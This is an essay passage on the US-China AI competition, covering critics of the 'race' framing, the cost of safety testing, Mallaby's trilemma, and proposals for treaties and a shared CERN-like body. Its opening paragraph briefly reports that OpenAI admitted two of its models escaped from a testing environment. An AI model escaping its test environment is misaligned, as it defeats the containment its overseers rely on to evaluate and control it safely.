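Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI security at the White House on 24 September 2026. The day before, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi telling Trump that if Americans feared losing control of their AI, they should do something about it themselves. That answer would suit Beijing, but an accident could make it harder to give. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Mallaby and Schneider spoke soon after OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment. Schneider expected real alarm in China once a Chinese model did the same.

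### Critics of the race

A month after Rachman's "supremacy" episode, the Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025) called the idea of a decisive battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

The evidence for lobbying is fairly good. Transformer's history of the idea describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the American military, warned about China while they were winning defence work. Palantir's contracts were worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received one for $249 million in 2022. American officials have also used the race to justify very different policies. Biden's officials cited it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and in May 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks cited it to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both policies can be defended, but a politician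 can't work out which chips to sell to whom from the goal of beating China alone.

But a company can profit from a warning that is true. Arms makers profited from the Cold War, and the Soviet missiles were real. The companies' financial interest is a good reason to check their claims against other evidence, but it doesn't show that China's progress is harmless.

Other critics deny that the race has a finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, calls the idea of a race with a single winner misleading, because the two countries are following different paths. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the term "AI race" a misnomer. The Lowy Institute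 recommends the writer Dan Wang's view that there is no race "with a clear end point". In The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. “Race”*, Chang Che writes that the first country to innovate is rarely the one that wins.

These critics are right about most of the economy. A factory or a hospital takes years to reorganise around a new technology, and a six-month lead in the laboratory may hardly matter by then. Their argument is weaker if AI systems can speed up AI research, because a small lead could then quickly become very large. Mallaby attributes a view like this to Anthropic in particular, and has called making superintelligence the goal a "singularity delusion". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that armies, governments and companies would still need time to put the best model to use.

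The two countries' companies are also more alike than the critics suggest. Schneider paraphrases the head of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, as saying that products are for losers and that real winners think only about artificial general intelligence. So at least one important Chinese company seems to believe that the race has a finish line. If enough competitors believe this, a race can begin even if there is no real prize.

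The most useful objection for policy is that safety rules set American companies back only slightly compared with America's lead in computing power. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and a law makes it spend one month testing each model before release. Customers would get the model a month late, but the company could train the next one in the meantime, so its lead in research would barely change. Some safety measures even help in the race, such as protecting a model from theft, since a rival could catch up immediately by stealing it. Chinese companies also already face a security assessment by their own government, so American companies wouldn't be the only ones with a test to pass.

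This argument supports testing and security but not a long pause in training, which would use up the lead. It also assumes the lead will last. Mallaby came back from a visit to China convinced the export controls on AI chips had failed, according to The Wire China. If he is right, the United States has less time to spare than the computing figures suggest, but a month of testing would still be worth the delay to catch a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

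### Mallaby's trilemma

American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm a worried public and keep innovation alive. Mallaby thinks these three goals conflict, and he calls the problem an "AI trilemma".

A government that lets companies release whatever they like may keep both its lead over China and its start-ups, but it frightens voters. Confining the most powerful models to a few closely supervised companies might reassure people without giving up the lead, but new competitors would struggle to enter the market. Slowing the frontier while leaving smaller companies alone would calm the public and protect much of the innovation, but it would give China time to catch up. These examples are simplified, since a cheap safety test may serve two of the goals at once, but the conflict becomes serious when the safety measure is expensive.

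An agreement with Beijing would make it easier for an American president to slow down, because the United States would lose much less if China slowed down too. Mallaby therefore wants the two countries to negotiate on AI safety as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Those negotiations suggest that enemies can make deals, but they dealt with weapons that belonged to governments. Ferguson counts two barely controlled AI races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. A treaty would deal with the race between companies only if each government could also make its own companies obey.

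Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has hardly any say in how the two countries build, test and govern AI. The Asia Research Institute looks to middle powers, and to a shared organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which many countries pool money and equipment under common supervision. Rachman has discussed with Robin Niblett, a former head of Chatham House, how middle powers such as Japan, Canada and Britain can work together on defence and trade now that the superpowers are so unpredictable. They would start further behind in AI than in those areas. A CERN for AI could give them expertise and some independent means of testing models, though not their own supply of chips.
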